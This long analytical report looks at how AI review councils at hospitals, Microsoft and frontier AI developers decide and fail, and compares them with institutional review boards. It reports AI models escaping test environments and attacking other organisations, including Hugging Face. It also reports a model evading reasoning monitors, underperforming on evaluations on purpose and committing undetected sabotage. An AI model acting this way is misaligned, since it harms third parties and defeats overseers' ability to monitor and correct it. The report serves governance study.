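Three hospital systems and Microsoft have published figures. UC Davis Health, in California, reports some results of its oversight committee's reviews. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of models that Duke manages. Stanford has published six assessments using FURM, its method for assessing whether AI tools are fair, useful and reliable. Microsoft reports counts for two types of review.

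| Organisation | Number of cases | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| UC Davis Health | 15 models approved or declined | 14 approved, some only if a pilot succeeded; one declined |
| Duke | 52 models under management in 2022 | Not a count of decisions |
| Stanford | Six tools assessed | Two moved into planning and implementation |
| Microsoft, sensitive uses | More than 450 in the year to June 2026; more than 1,900 since 2019 | No breakdown |
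| Microsoft, generative AI products and features | Nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026 | No breakdown |

UC Davis Health's committee approved 14 models and declined one, but it sent 11 of the 14 to data scientists and biostatisticians for a closer look at their features and performance. It declined the other model because the people involved did not agree on it, not because they found it unsafe. The clearest example of the committee stopping something is a separate decision to retire a model over questions about fairness, which a count of approvals and refusals would miss.

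Dividing one by 15 gives a refusal rate of about 7 percent, but this isn't reliable even for UC Davis Health, because other requests may have been pending or withdrawn and some of the approved models could still fail their pilots. A refusal there also isn't necessarily final. UC Davis Health tells applicants that the committee's written decision lists its concerns and recommends changes, and that the requester can escalate the case to a Health Data Oversight Committee.

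Duke's figure covers only the models that Duke took on, so it doesn't show how many were turned away. Four of Stanford's six tools did not move ahead, but they might have failed their assessments or just been waiting for a decision.

Johns Hopkins Medicine gives no counts of its decisions, but its review process would make them hard to interpret. Peairs (2025), who co-chairs its AI Oversight Council, lists two formal outcomes in *AI and Governance*, "advance" and "disapprove". In practice, the subcouncils that review proposals can also set one aside until the team corrects it, and they often ask for a pilot and another evaluation. The council decides separately whether to pilot a tool and whether to deploy it widely, so the same tool could get one approval and one refusal. An early tool for summarising patients' charts failed its trial, and Johns Hopkins then tried a newer version. This case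 could be counted as a refusal, an approval or a decision still open.

A hospital may also stop a tool for reasons unrelated to safety. At Stanford, a group that includes executives makes the final decision after a full assessment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, talks about quickly identifying and ending unsuccessful uses. He also warns that a department's idea will fail if it doesn't fit a larger strategy (Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026)). A long list of stopped projects at such a hospital could mean the committee is careful with money.

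Microsoft's numbers are much larger. In the year to June 2026, it handled almost a quarter of all its sensitive-use cases since 2019 and carried out 2,500 generative AI reviews, about ten every working day. Many of these cases were products for customers, so they don't show how Microsoft treats its own departments. The number involving agents is also unclear. Microsoft usually says that 30 percent of the sensitive-use cases involved agents, which would be at least 135, but in one summary it gives 30 percent as the share of generative AI reviews, which would be about 750.

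Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, but it doesn't say how many. The case studies in its 2026 report describe changes to projects rather than refusals. For example, Microsoft first released Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, only to selected adults in the United States. The team behind an image generator made a child-safety filter stricter, even though this also blocked some harmless images. Microsoft chose these examples, and all of them ended in a release.

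Automated tests can also stop a deployment without a council reviewing it. An agent on Microsoft's website answers customers' questions about products. The teams responsible for it test whether its answers are safe and match their sources, and they halt deployment if the results fall short. A council's records might not include those halts.

### Why a low refusal rate can mislead

Suppose employees at a company have 100 ideas for agents in a year. (The numbers are invented.)

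| What happened to the idea | Number of ideas |
|---|---|
| The team dropped it before submitting it | 30 |
| The council refused it | 2 |
| The council approved it with conditions | 40 |
| The council approved it unchanged | 28 |

Of the 100 ideas, 72 did not go ahead as their authors first planned. The council refused only two of the 70 proposals it received, or about 3 percent, so the refusal rate alone could give outsiders the impression that it approves almost everything.

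Another council might barely read its proposals. If departments submitted all 100 ideas and the council refused two and approved the other 98 unchanged, its refusal rate would be 2 percent, almost the same as the first council's, even though it affected only two ideas.

A refusal rate can fall because a council is effective. Suppose that in the first council's opening year, departments did not know its rules and submitted all 100 ideas, and the council refused 32. By the following year, departments knew what it would refuse, so they dropped 30 of those 32 ideas themselves. The refusal rate fell from 32 percent to 3 percent, although the council's standards had not changed and the same 68 agents went ahead.

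The figure of 72 probably exaggerates the council's influence. Some teams would have dropped their ideas anyway for lack of money, and some conditions only required what a department already planned to do. The council could reduce the second problem by keeping the original proposal with the approved version, so that anyone could see what the council changed.

The figure also doesn't measure how much good the council did. If 20 of the 30 dropped ideas were safe and useful, and teams gave up on them because they expected a long wait, the company lost 20 good agents. Neither the refusal rate nor the 72 would show that loss.

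### What happens if nobody checks the conditions

More than half of the 72 ideas were approved with conditions, which change an agent only if the department follows them. Suppose the council lets the sales department's scheduling agent draft messages but not send them. If nobody turns off the agent's permission to send, it can run as the department first proposed, even though the council's records show a conditional approval.

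Teams can also bring back dropped ideas by running the agents as shadow AI, meaning without the company's approval. The table shows how many of the 100 ideas the company actually stopped or changed in each case.

| | All dropped ideas stay dropped | Half of them run anyway | All of them run anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments follow all conditions | 72 | 57 | 42 |
| Departments follow half of them | 52 | 37 | 22 |
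| Departments follow none of them | 32 | 17 | 2 |

In the worst case, the council has stopped or changed only the two ideas it refused, just like the council that barely reads its proposals. Its records would be the same in all nine cases, with 70 proposals, 40 conditional approvals and two refusals, so the council can't tell from its records alone whether it affected two ideas or 72.

A reviewer can detect widespread neglect by checking a few agents. If departments ignored the conditions on ten of the 40 agents, a reviewer who inspected five at random would have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Inspecting ten agents would raise the chance to 96 percent. But the reviewer would have to inspect all 40 to be sure of finding every problem, which is another reason to prefer limits that software enforces.

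Some evidence suggests that organisations often ignore auditors' recommendations. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 percent had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor needed only one ignored recommendation to be counted, so the figure doesn't measure the share of recommendations that organisations ignore. The survey also dates from 2022, before most companies had agents.

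A reviewer also can't check an agent without knowing that it exists. *Overview* (2026), the opening chapter of an online guide to AI governance at academic medical centres, cites a 2025 survey of US health systems. In it, 84 percent had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10 percent had an automated inventory of the AI tools running in clinical settings. Others may keep a list by hand, so the share with any inventory is probably higher. However, if the list relies on departments to report their own tools, they are least likely to report the ones they would rather not discuss.

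### Two kinds of decoupling

Decoupling, the gap between formal structure and practice, can take two forms. Staff may ignore a policy, for example by running agents without the required approval. Or they may follow it without achieving its purpose, in which case every agent has a completed form, a risk tier and an approval but is no safer than it would have been without review.

An auditor can find missing approvals by comparing the register with the agents that are running. A useless review is harder to detect because its paperwork is complete. Earlier research had linked this problem to work whose results are hard to measure, so Ali and colleagues expected to find it in AI ethics. The results of a council's work are also hard to measure.

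Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees' coworkers were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but senior leaders gave little support. The companies organized their work around product launches, so safeguards that might delay a launch often risked not being adopted. Companies also rewarded results that staff could measure, which put people whose work prevented harm at a disadvantage.

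Raising concerns was risky for these workers, especially those from marginalised backgrounds. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Reorganisations could cause a council's conditions to be forgotten too. If the manager who promised to add a safeguard by June moves to another team in April, the new manager may never hear about the promise.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who took part may have been unusually frustrated, but companies with the most to hide may have had the strictest agreements.

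### "Minimum viable ethics"

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024). They were mainly engineers, researchers and product managers. To learn whether ethics work changed products, the research team asked about practices such as risk assessments separately from their effects.

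Ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, since a fix can delay a launch or remove a feature. One scientist joined a major project three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Participants from two companies said their employers had known before release about problems that later dominated the news, but had not made fixing them a priority.

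Sometimes the two sides compromised. One ethics team wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests and outputs. The product team thought the affected feature was too important to restrict, so it kept it and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. A council that counted accepted recommendations would record this as a success, even though the product team rejected the recommendation that mattered most to the reviewers.

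Product teams also preferred quick fixes that didn't address the cause of a problem. One company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and the list broke some of its other systems. A department could similarly satisfy a council's condition to "Prevent offensive messages" with a short list of banned words, without making the agent much safer.

The researchers call what survives this process "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features to release. Ethics staff usually succeeded when they could present a concern as a legal risk, a product flaw or a public relations crisis. One participant said a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by calling something a legal requirement. On a review council, a privacy officer who cites data protection law would therefore have more influence over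 the scheduling agent than a colleague who thinks customers will find its messages annoying.

Some interviews support a more favourable view of formal review. Companies with established procedures had several checkpoints before release, and named people had to approve each stage. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch. Participants also described senior leaders who read the documents closely and questioned test results that looked cherry-picked.

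Less urgent fixes often had to wait for a later release. The researchers found that teams were likely to keep postponing ethics work outside their formal goals. This is a good reason for a council to make the department meet an important condition before switching the agent on, while the department still needs something from the council.

Ahlawat and colleagues left out legal and policy staff, who might have described more successful interventions. Both interview studies predate the spread of agents and are mainly about ethics staff who tried to influence products, not council members with a vote. Deng and colleagues found that formal arrangements have become stronger since then, with more dedicated staff. But the scientist who was told that the findings didn't matter worked at a company with clear guidelines and release procedures, so these don't guarantee influence.

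### What Australia's financial supervisor found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined how a group of the largest firms used AI, and in April 2026 it wrote to the industry about their common weaknesses. According to APRA (2026), most firms understood that its existing standards applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice. APRA found gaps in how firms monitored AI after deployment, managed changes and retired old systems.

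APRA was also concerned about staff who used AI tools outside the approved controls. In many cases, firms had no means of preventing this and relied mainly on written policy or on detecting it afterwards. The finding is about unapproved use, so it doesn't show that staff ignored decisions by a review council. But it does show how a refusal could fail. Suppose a council refuses an agent that would read and answer customers' email:

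- With only a written policy, an employee can connect the agent anyway.
- With after-the-fact detection, the security team may notice the connection in its logs, perhaps after the agent has answered 300 customers.
- With a preventive control, the email system rejects the connection.

APRA also found that firms had not adjusted their identity and access systems for AI agents, and that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI. Partly for this reason, checks often came after deployment. Firms also relied on samples and one-off tests, although an AI system can change or get worse over time.

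APRA has better access than a survey company because it can examine the firms it supervises instead of relying on one employee's answers. However, the letter doesn't give the number of firms or how many had each weakness. APRA also wrote it to point out problems, and it includes no figures on deployments that firms refused or changed. It is good evidence that large financial firms had trouble enforcing their rules, but weak evidence about how their councils decide.

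### Too weak or too slow?

Business teams often have the opposite complaint, that councils stop too much by taking too long. FinCo's six-month wait for a low-risk prototype is the clearest example, but shorter delays can also be a serious problem. Ahlawat and colleagues found in interviews that product teams usually set goals for periods of two weeks to three months, so a three-month review can outlast the plan the project belonged to. Some product teams also resented ethics staff for telling them what was right for products they knew better.

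Whether a review is too slow depends on the agent. Suppose two agents would each save a company $5,000 a month, so delaying either one by three months for a review costs $15,000 in lost savings. One agent summarises internal documents and has a 5 percent chance of making a $20,000 mistake. The other makes payments and has a 5 percent chance of making a $1 million mistake. If the review would prevent either mistake, its expected benefit is $1,000 for the first agent, which is less than the delay costs, and $50,000 for the second, which is more.

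A council that treats all agents alike can therefore be too slow for some and too weak for others. Internal influence can make this worse. A team whose launch date was set by executives may go ahead despite objections, while a team without senior support waits its turn. If the launch backed by executives is also the riskier one, the council spends its effort on projects that need less review.

Delay can also weaken a council, because people start to avoid it, as they did at FinCo. Suppose a company's departments want to run 1,000 agents, of which 100 have a serious flaw. They submit 600, including 60 flawed ones, and run the other 400 without review. If the council catches 80 percent of the flaws it sees, it stops 48 flawed agents. The other 52 go into service, 40 of them without review.

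The company then adds another check. The council now catches 95 percent of flaws, but the wait doubles, and departments submit only 450 agents, including 45 flawed ones. The council stops about 43 of those, but 57 flawed agents go into service instead of 52, so the company is less safe than before it added the check.

This result depends on how many teams the longer wait discourages from submitting agents. The extra check would still have helped if departments had submitted more than about 505 agents. The example also assumes that flawed agents are spread evenly. If teams tend to hide their riskiest agents, the company would be worse off in both cases.

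A preventive control, such as denying a login to any agent the council hasn't approved, would force departments to submit all 1,000 agents, and the council with the extra check would stop 95 of the 100 flawed ones. But it would also have to review more than twice as many proposals as when departments submitted 450. Unless the company let low-risk agents through without a hearing, teams would complain more about delays, and they could no longer bypass the council.

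A company can test both complaints with three figures it could collect itself: the waiting time for low-risk proposals, the share of running agents missing from its register, and the share of conditions that departments have met. If waits are long but the register is complete and departments meet their conditions, the council is slow but not weak. If waits are long and a search of the company's systems finds dozens of unregistered agents, both complaints are probably right.

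## How does review work inside AI developers, and when has it failed?

Companies that develop AI publish more about individual release decisions than the companies that buy their agents do. At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives decide on releases with advice from internal experts, while at Google DeepMind an internal forum approves model releases. Developers publish a lot about test results but much less about who approved a release and why. Most of the failures that journalists have reported happened at companies that already had some kind of review.

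### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's process looks the most like a review council. Leaders from several departments form its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards for powerful new models. The group can only advise. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on the most serious risks from its models, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections. A council could give much the same answers about the sales department's scheduling agent.

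The policy dates from April 2025. It was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, when the company published a separate framework on complying with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. It can also delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (2024). The committee can use that power only if it learns about a dispute before the launch, so it matters a great deal whether the advisory group can take a rejected recommendation straight to the directors.

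According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on the condition that its directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. But executives, who have a launch schedule to meet, decide before the directors do.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* that the advisory group's leaders serve rotating one-year terms. The company wanted to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. However, a leader who must leave after a year may be reluctant to oppose an executive who could influence their next job.

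The advisory group also depends on other people for its evidence. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other teams. This source is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so the details deserve some caution. If the people who test a model now report to the manager who has to ship it, the advisory group will get its evidence from people with an interest in the launch.

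### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts first assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two decision-makers then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Afterwards they share their decision, the report and the colleagues' feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

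The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose it. It makes sense to involve directors here, since a company could use the argument to justify almost anything its competitors do. But the Responsible Scaling Officer has the job of interpreting the policy, and so helps decide whether the argument played a major role. The officer is also one of the two people who would lose sole control of the decision if it did.

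Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 of them, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. Any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. An outside firm also reviews the company's compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions.

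Risk reports come out every three to six months, so many releases fall between them. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders can read about those risks.

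Anthropic's executives have more discretion than they used to. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

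The change matters for review whether or not that argument is sound, because a fixed rule can stop a release even when the chief executive wants to go ahead. Without one, the decision depends more on the judgement of two people and on whether anyone can persuade them.

### Google DeepMind's launch forum

Google separates the review of models from the review of products that use them. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. Applications go through other launch forums and centralised reviews by risk experts. A council at a company that buys agents could copy this division, because a model that is safe enough to answer questions may not be safe enough to send emails.

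Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Google says the council complements the launch forums.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes other parts of the update but calls this section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

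### One release from start to finish

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is an example of how much a developer will publish about a release decision. Astra is a model, not a finished agent, but customers use it to run agents, and much of OpenAI's testing covered what it does with tools.

In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework requires safeguards at this level even during development. Later that month, OpenAI announced a pause in some model work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

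OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work, which was at first open only to a group of testers.

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a "system card", a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the system card for Astra. The table compares the overview with what a council would want in the record of its own decision.

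| What a decision record should cover | What the overview gives |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | Find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step |
| What protections apply | Stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring, and an alignment test that can block internal use |
| What improved | More resistance to misuse and prompt injection; fewer destructive actions in simulated workplaces |
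| What got worse | The model is harder to monitor |
| What the Safety Advisory Group recommended | Not given |
| Who approved the release | Not given |
| Whether anyone objected | Not given |
| What test result would have stopped the release | Not given |

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the fourth row. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected.

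This makes one of the good results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 90 cases, while Astra received 45 flags. Astra misbehaved 50 times if the monitors still caught 90 percent of cases, but 100 times, as often as Sol, if they caught only 45 percent.

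The improvement is probably real, because other tests also found Astra better aligned, and the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Still, a reviewer should have asked how many violations the monitors missed. The overview doesn't reveal whether anyone did, or how the people who approved the release weighed better behaviour against weaker monitoring.

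A company that buys an agent built on Astra can use this material to decide what to test, but it still needs its own review because OpenAI's tests don't cover the company's data, permissions or customers.

### An outside check on Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see the evidence behind an internal decision, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of it than most. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026). Two months later, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating research and development (METR, 2026). Both times, METR prepared a second review to cover changes Anthropic was making to its report. Those changes suggest that outside review had some effect, although Anthropic may have planned some of them anyway.

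For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. A release review could miss these agents if it starts only when a company plans to sell something.

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to mid-July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. This is the risk that a model with broad access pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic also accepts in its policy that a developer's argument for safety may at first rely heavily on what its models cannot yet do.

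An approval should last only as long as the reason for it holds. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe, even if the company keeps every control in place. Suppose a council approves the refund agent because its software can process only 50 refunds a day. When the supplier raises that limit to 4,000, the reason no longer applies, although nobody has weakened a safeguard. A council that writes down its reasons can review an agent again when one of them stops being true.

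Outside reviewers with private access can also check what a company leaves out of its public reports. Under its policy, Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, and formal outside reviewers comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. Without that check, redactions could give readers too favourable an impression.

The public version of the August report was detailed and contained embarrassing admissions. It ran to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among its subjects an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An agent like that would be the first thing for a company's review council to look for.

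Under Anthropic's policy, formal outside review usually starts too late to prevent a bad decision. Outside reviewers get the report after executives have decided, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. The company intends to work towards finishing outside review before the board and trust consider a report. Its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to assess the risk. According to Anthropic, the trust has also been able to request outside review since April 2026.

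### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models before the public could use them. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The report relied on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

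This was a bypass. Nobody had consulted the board about the model, so requiring a unanimous vote or adding a better security specialist would have made no difference.

Product teams often run small tests and may not think of them as deployments. But if a search engine has 100 million users, a test on 1 percent of them reaches a million people. A council's rules should therefore define a deployment by its effects, such as whether real customers see the output or whether the agent can change real records. Under that definition, a two-week trial of the sales department's scheduling agent would be a deployment even if the department called it a test, because customers would receive the agent's emails.

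If Microsoft's initial denial was an honest mistake, it suggests that whoever checked the facts could not easily find out which model had run in India. A register of the model used in each test would have let them check in minutes.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards for chatbots had allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the examples in question were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them.

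Nobody bypassed the reviewers here, and the group included most of the professions that guides recommend for a council, so broad membership evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. The document's length may be one reason. It ran to more than 200 pages, and each department may have read the parts closest to its own work and assumed that someone else had checked the rest. Reuters' account doesn't establish whether this happened, but a council can guard against it by asking a named member to read the whole proposal.

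Meta's reply leaves unclear whether the examples contradicted company policy or reflected it at the time. Either the approval process failed to check the standards against the policy they were supposed to apply, or the policy itself was the problem. In both cases, the written approval would have looked complete to an auditor.

As with a pre-approved category, a mistake in a standard affects every agent that follows it. If 40 agents each handle 500 conversations a day, one bad rule affects 20,000 conversations a day. A council should therefore review a standard much more carefully than any single agent.

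### Meta's automated risk reviews

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta also planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and other risks in new features. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, along with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But NPR saw internal documents showing that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

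NPR's report is weaker evidence of failure than the other two cases because it describes a plan and the worries of current and former employees, and doesn't identify a harmful launch that the new system let through. Automation could even help by giving human reviewers more time for difficult proposals.

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 changes a year, 50 of which have a serious problem. Reviewers who check every change in a hurry catch 30 of the 50. The company then lets software approve 900 changes and gives reviewers ten times as long for each of the other 100, and they now catch 90 percent of the serious problems in the changes they review. The company is safer if the software sends them 45 of the 50 problem changes, because they catch about 40, but less safe if it sends them only 25, because they catch about 22.

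The result depends on how the software routes each change, and the software relies on answers from the product team, which wants to launch. Unless people review a random sample of the changes the software approved, Meta or any other company might learn about missed problems only from the public.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, an AI start-up. This incident is one of the few involving agents with a public account of what staff had said beforehand.

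Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story in September 2026, and Business Standard also ran it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

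OpenAI disputes that it ignores such concerns. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising problems, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese account of the Times story. Pusateri also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

The executives' reply to the warning is damaging regardless of what happened later, because they cited the release date, which had no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough. The warning alone would be weaker evidence against them, since reporters can often find someone who predicted an accident, and executives at a large company presumably receive many warnings that come to nothing.

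Unlike in the India test, executives here overruled a concern that had reached them. They might also have overruled a formal objection from the Safety Advisory Group, since leadership can reject its recommendations. Only the board's committee could then have insisted on a delay. Employees said in the same Times story that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, according to the summary in 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

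The attack also began before the stage at which most companies do their main review. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI already had the necessary protections but had not applied them to the models it was testing. Those models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI changed its procedures before releasing Astra, which was not involved in the attack. Models must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally.

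Companies that buy agents can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the retailer tests its refund agent on the live payment system, the agent can lose money before the council sees the proposal. The council could allow early tests without a hearing if they use copies of the data and a payment system that can't pay anyone.

Other developers have had similar incidents, so OpenAI's management can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment to the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Several companies with different review processes evidently underestimated what their models could do during a test.

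OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. 凤凰网 reports that the company announced it would not release the model, while the summary of 杨's article describes the release as paused. The decision would count as a refusal only under the first description.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have four layers of control:

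- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

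The arrangement resembles the three lines that many companies already use, with an outside auditor added. For internal review, it mainly means that more people have a duty to check the process. An internal team whose job was to test the controls might have taken the two OpenAI employees' complaint about monitoring more seriously than executives with a release date did. The outside auditor would also go further than Anthropic's July policy, which requires outside review of a risk report's substance only in certain cases.

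But a release doesn't need approval from any of the four layers. The board committee might delay a release while the company fixes a problem, if its members are willing to confront the chief executive. OpenAI already had a board committee with the authority to delay launches when its models attacked Hugging Face.

Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The accord covers only companies that train and deploy the most capable models, so a retailer that buys a refund agent from a signatory would have no new duty to review the agent.

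## How do councils compare with institutional review boards?

If an institutional review board (IRB) rejects a study, nobody else at the institution can approve it. Few review councils have that much power over an agent. IRBs get this power from federal rules and have used it for decades, so researchers know far more about their decisions than about those of councils. IRBs reject very few studies and require changes to many, but nobody has measured how much safer they make participants.

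### How an IRB works

Congress created the institutional review board system in 1974, after the Tuskegee study was exposed. In that study, the US Public Health Service had enrolled Black men with syphilis and had not offered them penicillin, even after it became the standard treatment. The new law required institutions that wanted federal health money for research on people to set up a review board, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office.

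The detailed rules, known as the Common Rule, are in Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes a plain copy titled *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). An institutional review board needs at least five members, including at least one who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one who has no ties to the institution, either directly or through close family. A member with a conflict of interest may answer the board's questions but takes no other part in the review.

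Institutional review board rules are less strict about who attends. A full review needs a majority of members in the meeting, including a nonscientist, but the member from outside the institution doesn't have to be there. A majority of those present can approve a study, so on a five-member board, three people can hold a meeting and two of them can approve the study.

An IRB can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. Senior officials may block a study the board approved but may not approve one it didn't. Under the same rule, a chief executive could cancel an agent the council had approved but couldn't launch one it had refused.

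How much review a study gets depends mainly on its risk:

- Exempt research needs no ordinary review. It includes many anonymous surveys and studies of public data.
- Expedited review is for certain kinds of research with minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations, and for minor changes to approved studies. One experienced member can approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can disapprove it.
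- Everything else needs a full review at a meeting.

A study that needed a full review must go back to the board at least once a year, until researchers are only analyzing data or collecting follow-up data from participants' ordinary care. Researchers must also get approval before they change a study, unless participants are in immediate danger. The board can suspend a study if researchers break its conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

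| Feature | IRB under the federal rules | Corporate review council |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Federal rules, which institutions must promise to follow to get federal research money | Management |
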